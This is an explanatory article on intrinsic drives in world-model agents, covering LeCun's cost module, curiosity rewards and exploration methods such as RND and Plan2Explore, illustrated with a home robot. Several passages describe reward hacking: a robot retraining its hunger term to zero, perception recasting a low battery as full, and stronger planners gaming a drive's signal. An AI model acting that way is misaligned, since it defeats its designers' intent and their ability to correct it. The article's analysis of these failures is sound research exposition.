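# Intrinsic drives in world-model agents: curiosity, sociality and safety constraints

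## Agents, world models and built-in drives

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. A person usually gives it a task, such as winning a game or bringing a cup. Some researchers also want to give agents *drives*, which are built-in signals that make certain outcomes preferable whatever the current task. Curiosity is the most studied drive. Others include keeping a battery charged and, in a few proposals, an interest in people.

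World-model agents compute their drives from a *world model*, a learned predictor of how the agent's situation will change given its actions. Yann LeCun set out the best-known plan for such an agent in a 2022 position paper. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of lecture slides on that paper, gives LeCun's aim as a machine that acts on its own "intrinsic objectives" and doesn't depend on fixed programs, or on guidance and rewards that come from outside it.

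### A robot in an unfamiliar flat

A home robot with wheels, an arm, a camera, a microphone and a battery has just arrived in a flat full of cupboards it has never opened. The one resident would like company on some evenings and on others would like the robot to stay quietly in the hall, but no sensor measures what the resident wants. The battery is easy to monitor because a gauge shows its charge. Finding out what the cupboards hold is harder, because the robot has to open them and could break the glasses in some of them.

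The robot is an *embodied* agent because it acts through a body, with sensors and motors. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far, together with the current task, to a probability for each possible action. The policy needs this history because the camera shows only part of the flat. For example, a mug put in a cupboard ten minutes ago is still there, but the current image doesn't show it.

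*Reward* is a number the agent tries to raise and *cost* is a number it tries to lower; each is the other with the sign flipped. Designers can pack a good deal into that one number. Zhu's example for a robot mixes task success, execution time, energy use and safety. Rewards arrive step by step, so the agent also needs a way to add them up, and the usual one is *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight:

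J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, normally a little below 1, and E is the average over random outcomes. A good policy makes J large. The choice of γ determines how much later rewards count. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used 0.997 for its agent, Dreamer 4. At that value, a reward loses half its weight about every 231 steps. For a home robot making ten decisions a second, that is about 23 seconds, so running out of battery an hour from now would count for almost nothing.

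In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun summarizes a world model as "state, action, next state". Given an estimate of the current state and a possible action, the model predicts the next state. Most of the work of predicting the next camera image pixel by pixel would go into details like the grain of a cupboard door, so many world models first compress observations into a *latent state* and make their predictions there. An encoder φ maps the history hₜ to a latent state zₜ = φ(hₜ), and a dynamics model gives p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next latent state given the current one and the action aₜ.

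Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the true state of the environment. The true state of the flat includes the cracked glass at the back of the shelf, but the latent state holds only what the encoder has learned to keep. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the same constant for every input, so the next latent state is perfectly predictable but useless for any decision. Less extreme encoders can also keep what is easy to predict and drop something the agent needs. They might well drop a weary tone in the resident's voice, and a drive computed from the latent state alone could not then respond to it.

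### Two ways to use a world model

An agent can consult its world model at the moment of action, or its designers can use the model beforehand to train a policy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the names decision-time planning and background planning. For a robot on its way to the charging dock, planning at the moment of action goes roughly like this:

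1. The encoder turns the latest observations into a latent state.
2. A search procedure proposes many action sequences, each of them H steps long.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead, and a scoring function rates the results. In Zhu's goal-reaching version the score is the expected distance between the final latent state, zₜ₊ₕ, and the latent state of the goal (here, sitting on the dock).
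4. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and starts again from step 1.

This loop is called *model-predictive control*, and engineers used it long before anyone learned the model from data. Step 4 matters because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors build up. Fresh observations help, though perhaps not by much. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it saw only the first observation, and in 30% when it observed and replanned after every step. Looking thirty steps ahead with no new observations reached 36% but used six times the rollout computation. Other models and tasks could give quite different figures, but replanning evidently doesn't always make up for a short planning horizon or a weak model.

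The other use is to run the world model as a simulator for training the policy. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and a learned reward predictor scores that state. Repeating these steps produces sequences that researchers call *imagined trajectories*. Over many of them, reinforcement learning (adjustment by trial and error towards higher reward) shifts the policy towards the actions that scored well. The trained policy then outputs actions without needing a search.

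The Dreamer family is the best-known line of work on such agents. Hafner and colleagues built Dreamer 4 in three stages. They trained a world model on recordings of the video game Minecraft, then taught it to predict players' actions and task rewards as well, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside the model. Imagined trajectories have limited length, so a *critic*, a trained component that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, accounts for rewards after the trajectory ends. Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. This approach is appealing for robotics because a half-trained policy can make mistakes in the model without damaging real objects. However, Zhu points out that the policy depends on the accuracy of the model, above all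 in situations outside the training data.

A drive is easier to change in a planner than in a trained policy, because the planner's score is a separate component. If the resident asks for quiet, the designers' software can add a penalty for noise, and the next plan will reflect it. In a trained policy, the reward has already shaped the network's weights, so a request for quiet changes behaviour only if the designers trained the policy with such requests as an input, or if they train it again. However, a planner has to search at every step, and a robot about to drop something may not have time for that.

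### Tasks and drives

Dreamer 4 works on assigned tasks. Zhu writes this kind of reward as r_g(s, a), where g is the task, so the reward function changes with the task. A drive stays the same whichever task the user picks. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) adds the condition that a reward is intrinsic only if the agent can compute it from its own observations, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Surprise at the contents of a cupboard therefore counts as intrinsic, but a score that a programmer assigns after looking at a floor plan does not. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom finds it interesting while the other wants the grade.

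Two literatures use the word "intrinsic" differently. Psychologists use it for activity done for its own sake, such as play or exploration, so *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* classes food and the avoidance of pain as *extrinsic* motivation. LeCun's "intrinsic cost" includes pain and hunger, as *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains. Social roboticists tend towards LeCun's usage. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, their work on intrinsic motivation has mostly concerned a robot's internal needs. The home robot's low battery is therefore an extrinsic matter to a psychologist and an intrinsic one to LeCun, but the word "drive" covers both senses.

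A drive and a task can also operate together. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes designs that combine an intrinsic reward with the task reward by a fixed formula, and others that use the intrinsic reward alone. In the simplest formula, the total reward is r_task + β·r_drive. If a robot fetching a mug passes an unopened cupboard, the weight β determines how long a detour it will make to look inside.

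### Training aids and lasting objectives

Curiosity can be a *training aid* or a *lasting objective*. Suppose the manufacturer runs the home robot in test flats with a curiosity drive switched on, and the robot's world model improves as it opens cupboards and pushes chairs about. If the manufacturer then drops the curiosity reward, uses the improved model to train a policy for tidying and fetching, and ships the robot with that policy, curiosity was a training aid. If the robot instead ships with the curiosity drive still active, so that it still treats an unopened cupboard as a reason to open it, curiosity is a lasting objective.

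In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 drives as training aids. In each run, one policy learned to maximise the drive's reward, and a world model learned from the experience that policy gathered. The researchers trained a separate policy on the task reward and tested that one. The drive could therefore affect the world model only through the experience collected. Across 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, many of the drives led to results as good as those of an agent trained on the task reward from the start. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent had to learn from images, the best drive reached 51% of such an agent's performance.

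These results support using drives to build world models. They show very little about what it would be like to live with a permanently curious robot, because the tested policy had no reward for novelty.

LeCun's proposal is the clearest case of a lasting objective. Meta AI's summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), describes the intrinsic cost as hard-wired and immutable, and gives the agent's ultimate goal as "to minimize the intrinsic cost over the long run". The agent also has temporary costs for particular tasks.

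Switching off a curiosity reward does not by itself turn a lasting objective into a training aid. A policy that has learned to seek novelty will keep seeking it, because the habit is in its weights. The distinction depends on which objective the designers optimised the final policy or planner for. Some cases are mixed, as when designers add a novelty bonus to the task reward and fade it out during training. If they end training too early, the policy will still make some detours in search of novelty.

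Curiosity in animals can be seen as both a training aid and a lasting drive. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* suggests that intrinsic motivations may have evolved because they lead animals to gain knowledge and skills that later help them survive and reproduce. Over evolutionary time, curiosity therefore looks like a training aid. But it persists into adulthood, and animals explore without thinking of their descendants. LeCun's architecture copies this arrangement with built-in drives that stay in place as the agent learns.

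Intrinsic drives also fail differently as training aids than as lasting objectives. A badly designed training aid wastes time and data, and the robot may break things during training, but the designers can test the resulting policy before the robot enters anyone's home. With a lasting objective, any gap between the signal and what the designers meant by it affects the robot's behavior for as long as the robot runs. Better planning makes this worse because a stronger search finds more ways to increase the signal without doing what the designers intended.

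### Origins and present interest

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik described something very like planning with a world model. He wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arose (quoted by Keller and colleagues).

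Belikov credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. In papers from the early 1990s, Schmidhuber paired a network that chose actions with a second network that predicted their results, and rewarded the first for finding situations from which the second could still learn. Researchers in developmental robotics, who try to have robots learn somewhat as infants do, adopted the idea in the 2000s. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan worked on robots that sought out whatever they were currently getting better at predicting. They also divided computational motives into knowledge-based and competence-based ones. Roughly, the first kind concerns how well the agent can predict, and the second concerns what it can do. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* reviews this division. The neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb later worked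 with Oudeyer to connect such algorithms with attention and information-seeking in the brain.

World models now attract large investments. Yann LeCun left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a world-model company in Paris that raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Another world-model company, World Labs (2026), agreed in September to join the chipmaker AMD.

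The leading agents deployed in 2026, however, are language-model systems, and drives of this kind play little part in their training. Developers first train them to predict text, then reward them for completing tasks, for giving answers that people rate highly, and for writing programs or proofs that pass a check. Most evidence about drives therefore comes from games, simulated bodies and laboratory robots. Zhu notes that recent studies also use general-purpose language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude, to control robots.

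## How a drive is connected to a world model

A planner compares predicted states, so a drive can influence it only by changing the scores those states receive. In LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a single component called the cost module does all the scoring. The rest of the architecture supplies it with states and acts on the scores.

### The six modules

LeCun divides the agent into six modules. In the home robot, they would do the following:

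- Perception turns camera images, sounds and gauge readings into an estimate of the current state.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss, such as the mug behind the cupboard door, and predicts where a sequence of actions would lead.
- The actor proposes action sequences and improves them.
- The cost module gives any actual or predicted state a single number. LeCun calls this number the energy and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort.
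- Short-term memory stores states together with their times and costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. When the robot has to find a mug, for example, it primes perception to look for mugs.

LeCun assumes all the modules are *differentiable*, meaning software can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. By chaining these calculations, the robot can work out how a slightly gentler pull on a door would change the cost of a state three seconds later.

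The cost module adds up two kinds of cost:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Here s is the latent state. IC is the *intrinsic cost*, the discomfort of the state itself. Each ICᵢ is one built-in drive, and uᵢ is its weight. TC is the *trainable cost*, LeCun's version of the critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost. A robot at the far end of the apartment with 30% charge still has a low intrinsic cost, but a critic trained on a few cases where the battery ran out would give that state a high cost.

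Meta AI's February 2022 summary listed critic training among the undefined parts of the design. The paper, published that June, gives a simple rule. The critic retrieves a stored state from time τ and the intrinsic cost (IC) recorded δ steps later, then adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error between that cost and its own prediction (TC), (IC(s at τ+δ) − TC(s at τ))².

The critic can therefore be no better than the memory it relies on. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that this memory is an unstructured buffer with no rule for forgetting, no index by time and no way to consolidate its contents. The objection about time is mistaken, because states in LeCun's memory can be looked up by time. The objections about forgetting and consolidation seem fair, and LeCun concedes that the details of the memory are "somewhat fuzzy".

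### One planning cycle

LeCun's planning cycle is a form of model-predictive control in which the actor keeps revising a single plan. Suppose the robot is standing in front of a closed cupboard:

1. Propose: the actor suggests gripping the handle, pulling hard and looking inside.
2. Simulate: the world model predicts the states s[1], s[2], … s[T] that would follow. In some of them the door jerks open and strains the robot's arm.
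3. Score: the cost module scores every predicted state, and the total is F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]). The sight of unfamiliar contents lowers the total, and the strain on the arm raises it.
4. Revise: the actor calculates how a small change to each action would change F. A weaker pull would lower it, so the actor weakens the pull and returns to step 2, until F stops falling.
5. Act: the robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then replans.

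After each action, memory stores the new states and costs for training the critic later.

Step 4 works well when costs change smoothly, but a glass on the edge of a shelf either falls or stays put. Just short of the tipping point, a small change to the pull doesn't change the predicted cost. LeCun accepts that these cases may need other methods, such as tree search.

Taken literally, step 3 also counts some costs more than once. If the arm hits a shelf at the fifth time step of the plan, the total includes the intrinsic cost of that state and might also include the critic's forecasts of it from earlier states. Planners usually avoid this by adding the critic's estimate only at the last predicted state. LeCun says the total is "generally" a sum over time steps, so the repeated counting is probably due to loose description rather than a deliberate choice.

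The cycle above predicts only one future, but the resident might walk into the kitchen, leave the flat or stay on the sofa. With three possible outcomes at each step, ten steps give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, futures. LeCun suggests sampling some of them and pruning the rest. The actor can then look for a plan with a low average cost, or for one whose cost also varies little across futures.

Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan just one thing at a time. In LeCun's design, the agent therefore trains a fast policy to copy the actions that planning produced. The drives shape that policy only through the plans it copied.

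### The drives LeCun names

LeCun's bodily drives are the most concrete. A robot's cost function would penalize excessive force on its parts, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, heavy power use, a low battery, and holding a dangerous tool. A legged robot might also have a drive to stand up and walk.

Two other drives are meant to widen the range of situations on which the world model trains. Curiosity lowers the cost of new experiences, and the other drive favours actions with a visible effect on the world. LeCun also wants social drives. The agent would seek people's company, find interaction and praise rewarding, and have a lower cost when people nearby show joy and a higher one when they are in pain.

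A designer could write the battery term in one line. LeCun names the social drives without writing out a formula for any of them.

He insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside intervention can change it. Otherwise he expects "a kind of behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behaviour. The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but it could happen if the robot were able to train its own hunger term to reduce cost. The simplest solution would be a term that outputs zero at every battery level, so the robot would register no hunger even with a flat battery.

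The configurator can change the weights uᵢ, however, so that the agent concentrates on different things at different times. LeCun limits it to this simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost because more complex adjustments might make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He lets the configurator adjust the critic much more freely, for example to represent subgoals such as getting a nut onto a screw.

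### The same drives with different weights

Simply reweighting the drives can still change what the robot does. Suppose it has three plans and three drives: hunger, novelty and company. This example omits the critic to keep the arithmetic short. Lower costs are better, so a plan that shows the robot nothing new has a high novelty cost.

| Plan | Hunger | Novelty | Company | Total with weights (1, 1, 1) | Total with weights (3, 1, 1) | Total with weights (1, 2, 1) |
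|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Open a cupboard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Follow the resident | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

With equal weights, the robot follows the resident. If the drives stay the same but the weight on hunger is tripled, it goes to the dock. Doubling the weight on novelty instead sends it to the cupboard, though raising that weight from 1 to 1.2 is enough.

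Fixing the drives therefore does not determine the robot's behaviour. LeCun wants this to some extent. He prefers objectives to programmed behaviours because an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it when circumstances change. But to predict what the robot will do, its designers would need to know how the configurator sets the weights, and LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. He also leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. Learning could change the weights, and so the robot's priorities, even if every ICᵢ stayed the same. The formula allows a weight of zero, so the configurator could in effect switch pain off.

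Some compromise plans will never be selected, whatever the weights. A fourth plan, in which the robot goes to the dock through the living room and passes an unfamiliar shelf, might have costs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. None of the three original plans beats it on all three drives. But their average costs on the three drives are 0.43, 0.57 and 0.57, all lower than the fourth plan's, so for any positive weights the configurator picks, at least one of them will have a lower total. A different rule, such as choosing the plan whose highest cost is lowest, would select the fourth plan.

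### Why curiosity does not fit the formula

The novelty cost of 0.1 for opening the cupboard is reasonable the first time. By the tenth time, the robot knows what is inside, and the cost should be close to 1. But the state s could be the same both times, with the same open door and the same six glasses. A fixed function ICᵢ(s) would then return the same cost, making the tenth opening as attractive as the first.

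The missing input is what the agent has already learned. LeCun's account of curiosity depends on it, because he wants the agent to explore where the world model's predictions are "currently inexact or uncertain". Where that is depends on the model's training so far, and a cupboard looks the same whether or not the model has been trained on it.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning. A common novelty bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β scales the bonus. The bonus on the fourth visit is half the bonus on the first. The novelty reward in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) also depends on how often each observation has occurred in the agent's history. Bonuses based on prediction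 error change too, because the predictor's weights change as it trains. In each case the reward for a given state depends on information the policy doesn't receive, so the usual guarantees that reinforcement learning will converge on a good policy no longer apply.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues solve this problem by adding the missing information to the state. If the robot's state includes a count of how often it has opened each cupboard, the novelty bonus becomes a fixed function again. The policy must then handle a larger state, but in their experiments, which included mazes and 3D navigation, agents explored better with the extra information.

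LeCun could make the same fix by letting s include a record of what the agent has learned. This record is short for counts, but for curiosity based on a neural network's prediction error, a complete record would have to include all the network's weights, so a practical agent would need a rough summary of them.

The planner would also have to update the record while it imagines. With β = 1, a plan that opens four new cupboards earns a bonus of 4. A plan that opens one new cupboard four times also earns 4 if the counts stay frozen during planning, but it earns only 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50, or about 2.8, if the world model updates the counts at each imagined step.

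With this repair, "immutable" has to describe the rule β/√N, which can stay the same for the robot's whole life while any one cupboard's score falls.

### A drive module that learns

The drive module that Keller and colleagues built for their comparison of 24 drives has more inputs than LeCun's formula. In the notation used here, with rewards in place of costs, it computes

xₜ = f(sg(zₜ))

rₜ = g(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁; mₜ)

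The latent state zₜ comes from the world model, and the module uses only the part that carries the model's running memory. Some drives use a function f to extract features from this state, while others use it directly. The reward rₜ depends on the features before and after the action, on the action aₜ, and on mₜ, which holds anything else the drive needs, such as a memory of earlier states.

A simple curiosity drive needs the extra inputs because it predicts xₜ₊₁ from xₜ and aₜ. It compares this prediction with the world model's output and returns the size of the error as the reward. When the robot pulls a handle, the reward depends on how much the result differs from the drive's prediction for that pull. A score based on the final state alone would miss this difference.

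The module's predictors learn from real experience and then score imagined transitions. This conflicts with LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost not be trainable. Only the rule for assigning reward stays fixed, for example "reward prediction error", while the predictors' parameters change throughout training. This is hard to avoid for curiosity, since a predictor that never learned would keep making the same errors on an object no matter how often the agent saw it.

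The "sg" in the equation stands for *stop-gradient*. Latent states pass from the world model to the drive, but no training signal passes back, so the drives in this study could affect the world model only through the experience collected. LeCun suggests letting gradients of the cost flow back through perception and the world model, for both learning and planning. Perception could then learn to reduce the hunger cost by representing a low battery as a full one, which a stop-gradient prevents.

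Keller and colleagues' drives also differ in how they treat repetition in imagination. Some, adapted from the earlier methods APT and RE3, compare imagined states with a store of real ones and add nothing to the store during imagination. An imagined trajectory can therefore collect the same novelty reward repeatedly, as in the plan that opened one cupboard four times. Another drive, Never Give Up, compares each state with earlier ones in the same trajectory, so repetition receives less reward, but in imagination the comparison covers at most the previous 15 steps.

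Each run used a single drive, so the agents never had to weigh novelty against a low battery or a lonely resident. The study therefore does not help solve LeCun's problem of how to set the drives' relative weights.

### A fixed controller for learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that engineers decide when and how today's models learn, and that the models learn almost nothing after deployment. They propose an agent with three systems. System A learns by observing and includes the world model. System B learns by acting and includes policies and planning. System M, for "meta-control", controls when the other two learn or act and what data they receive.

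System M doesn't process images or motor commands. It reads a small set of signals, which the paper sorts into three kinds using examples from animals:

| Kind of signal | Examples | Effects in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (about the agent's own knowledge) | Uncertainty, unexpected outcomes | Uncertainty can make an animal decline to act on what it knows; surprise shifts it towards exploration |
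| Species-specific (features of the surroundings that evolution has made important) | Faces, direct gaze, looming objects | Faces attract an infant's attention; threats cause freezing and vigilance |
| Somatic (bodily) | Hunger, pain | Hunger increases exploration; pain interrupts plans and can produce learning from a single event |

Many of these signals need little computation. According to the paper, infants' preference for faces is just a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

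In response, System M opens and closes connections between the other systems and an episodic memory. Suppose the home robot's gripper strains against a stuck door. In the 2022 design, the strain raises the cost of that state and the actor looks for a plan with a lower cost. With System M modelled on animal pain, the robot would abandon the plan, pull its arm back by reflex, and later replay the event so the world model could learn from it. The signal would then control how the robot learns as well as which state it prefers.

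Dupoux and colleagues want System M's rules to be hardwired as a fixed table that determines when to explore, plan or act. They admit this "may seem a bit extreme", given that people acquire new ways of learning at school, but argue that a fixed controller can still support such learning. For instance, when a teacher points at something, the controller could send it to Systems A and B.

Engineers would not write the table by hand. An outer loop, modelled on evolution, would search for it. Let G be a set of parameters that plays the part of a genome:

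A₀, B₀, M = Init(G)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The first line describes how a newborn agent is built from G. The second describes its life, in which A and B learn from the environment Env under the control of M, which stays fixed throughout. When the life ends, a fitness function L scores how A and B developed, and the outer loop adjusts G to lower L in later generations. Each life supplies only one data point, so the search would take millions of simulated lives. The paper calls the design a blueprint and describes fully autonomous learning of this breadth as "probably decades away".

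*TFGN* (2026), a paper on continual training for language models, describes one of its methods as the first implementation of the framework at language-model scale. In this method, System A predicts the network's own next state, and System M uses the prediction errors to control which training updates go ahead. A language model has no battery or gripper, so the method provides little evidence about how the bodily signals would work in a robot.

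The 2026 proposal partly closes the gap over curiosity by making prediction error, uncertainty and learning gain explicit inputs. It also replaces the unexplained configurator with a fixed table, but nobody has yet specified its entries. The paper leaves the detailed routing rules out of scope, and it doesn't specify what System M should do when a low battery and an unfamiliar cupboard require different modes.

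Designers had to write the intrinsic cost in the 2022 scheme, but in the newer one they make only the fitness function and the simulated environments by hand. The outer loop then finds internal signals that do well in those environments. If no simulated flat contains a resident who wants to be left alone, nothing in the search favours a controller that responds to one. Dupoux and colleagues compare the danger to addiction in animals, whose internal signals can diverge from the survival needs they evolved to serve.

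The two papers also differ on outside intervention. LeCun proposed an intrinsic cost that could not be modified from outside. Dupoux and colleagues write that people may need to audit System M, and be able to intervene in it or constrain it, to keep autonomous learners under control.

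## Curiosity: rewarding what the model can still learn

A curiosity drive needs a fixed rule that turns the agent's current knowledge into a reward. The obvious rule is to reward the agent wherever its world model predicts wrongly. This often works, but it has a well-known flaw that most later rules are meant to fix.

Suppose the home robot finds a television showing static and a cupboard with an unusual latch. It visits each three times, and its world model trains after every visit. The static is random, so the model predicts it no better on the third visit than on the first. The latch always works the same way, so the model's prediction error there halves with each visit.

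| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the television | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Error on the latch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Fall in error on the television | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in error on the latch | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A robot rewarded for prediction errors earns 3 from the television and 1.75 from the latch after three visits to each, so it prefers the television. After ten visits the totals would be 10 and just under 2, so it would keep watching indefinitely. A robot rewarded for reducing its prediction errors prefers the latch, and has no reason to return once it can predict how the latch behaves.

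Raw error fails here because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The robot's uncertainty about the latch is *epistemic*, meaning that more data would remove it. Its uncertainty about the static is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness that no amount of data removes. Researchers call the result the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. Some methods that can ignore the first television fail with the second.

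### Prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this reward:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ compresses an observation into a list of features, φ̂ is the model's prediction of the next features given the current features and the action, and η sets the scale. The rule needs two consecutive observations and the action between them.

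The choice of φ protects the agent from some kinds of noise. A network learns to predict which action the agent took from the observations just before and after it, and φ consists of the features the network learns for this task. Leaves moving outside the window don't help predict the action, so training doesn't push φ to include them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover both what the agent controls and what can affect the agent, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The training method directly encourages only the first. A resident walking towards the home robot matters to the robot, but gives little information about which way the robot just moved its arm.

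An agent with curiosity as its only reward got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

The protection can fail when the robot has a remote control. If pressing a button fills the screen with a random picture, the picture is good evidence that the robot pressed the button. The features may therefore include parts of the picture, and the robot can keep producing prediction errors by pressing the button.

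Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, RND, starts with a network f that has random weights and never trains. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output, and the reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The only input is the current observation x, and f always gives the same output for the same x, so there is nothing random to predict. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first is a reason to explore, and RND is designed to remove the second and third.

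On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. An otherwise similar agent that earned reward for errors in predicting the next frame averaged 400. That agent went back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so the agent could not predict which room it would be in next when it stood at the doorway, and its errors there kept earning reward, as they would in front of a noisy television.

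RND had trouble with longer plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, which it rarely did. Burda and colleagues also noticed that the agent tended to keep interacting with dangerous objects after collecting the rewards it had learned to obtain.

### Information gain and disagreement

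Prediction error is a stand-in for what the agent expects to learn. *Expected information gain* measures this directly:

I(hₜ₊₁; w | sₜ, aₜ) = H(hₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − H(hₜ₊₁ | w, sₜ, aₜ)

In this formula, hₜ₊₁ stands for the features of the next observation and w for the parameters of the correct model, which the agent doesn't know. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the correct model.

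If the robot thinks the latch is equally likely to lift or to slide, its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the correct model would remove all of it, so trying the latch is worth 1 bit. The robot's total uncertainty about a screen that shows one of two pictures at random is also 1 bit, but knowing the correct model would remove none of it, so watching is worth 0 bits.

This assumes the robot already knows that the screen is random. A robot that has never seen static learns something from the first few frames, so a little early interest in the television is reasonable.

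To calculate the gain exactly, the agent would need a probability for every possible model. Hou and colleagues note that the usual ways to estimate one, such as Bayesian neural networks, are expensive for images. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used a cheaper approximation in an agent called Plan2Explore. They trained an ensemble of five small networks to predict the next features. The networks started from different weights and saw the data in different orders. The reward was the variance of their predictions:

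D(sₜ, aₜ) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The networks' predictions tend to differ where training data is scarce, and they converge as the networks train on that kind of experience.

The formula uses only a state and an action, so a world-model agent can calculate it for states it has only imagined. With Pathak's reward, the agent is rewarded after it has seen the outcome, when the outcome is already less novel. Sekar and colleagues found that their agent, which planned further ahead, did better than a version that could look only one step beyond its past experience.

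Disagreement also tends to fade on static. The networks minimise squared error, so their best prediction for a random outcome is its average. Suppose a screen is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and each network predicts the average of its own n training frames. The expected variance between networks is then 0.25/n, which is 0.0625 after 4 frames and 0.0025 after 100, as their predictions converge on grey (0.5). Their squared prediction error, however, still averages at least 0.25, so a robot rewarded for error would keep watching the screen.

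The argument assumes that there are enough frames and that the networks converge. Detailed, very noisy images need a lot of data, and early in training the networks may disagree more about static than about the latch. If they keep training on small batches of recent frames, each network will keep shifting towards its latest batch. The average can also change, for example when the television switches from static to a football match. In all these cases the networks continue to disagree although the robot is learning little or nothing useful.

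Plan2Explore did well on 20 simulated control tasks with images as its only input. It explored without task rewards, yet a task policy later trained inside its world model nearly matched Dreamer, which received task rewards throughout. In the most telling comparison, Dreamer learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. The world model trained on its data was little use for running backwards or doing flips, but Plan2Explore's model supported all of these tasks. Sekar and colleagues ran each experiment with only three random seeds.

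### Learning progress

Rewarding the fall in error goes back to Schmidhuber's early work. Pathak and colleagues mentioned the idea in 2017 but wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure progress. Hou and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called Learning Progress Monitoring:

r = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

Here εₜ is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on what just happened. A second network, g, estimates the average log error that the previous version of the model made in the same situation. This network needs only the current observation oₜ, the action aₜ and a store of recent errors.

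A simpler design would save the previous model and run it on the new observation. Hou and colleagues show that comparing two single models can produce a negative reward even when the data were informative, so they use an average instead. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero and is otherwise at least proportional to it. The theorem as stated gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two experiences gets the larger reward, although they describe the reward as rising with information gain.

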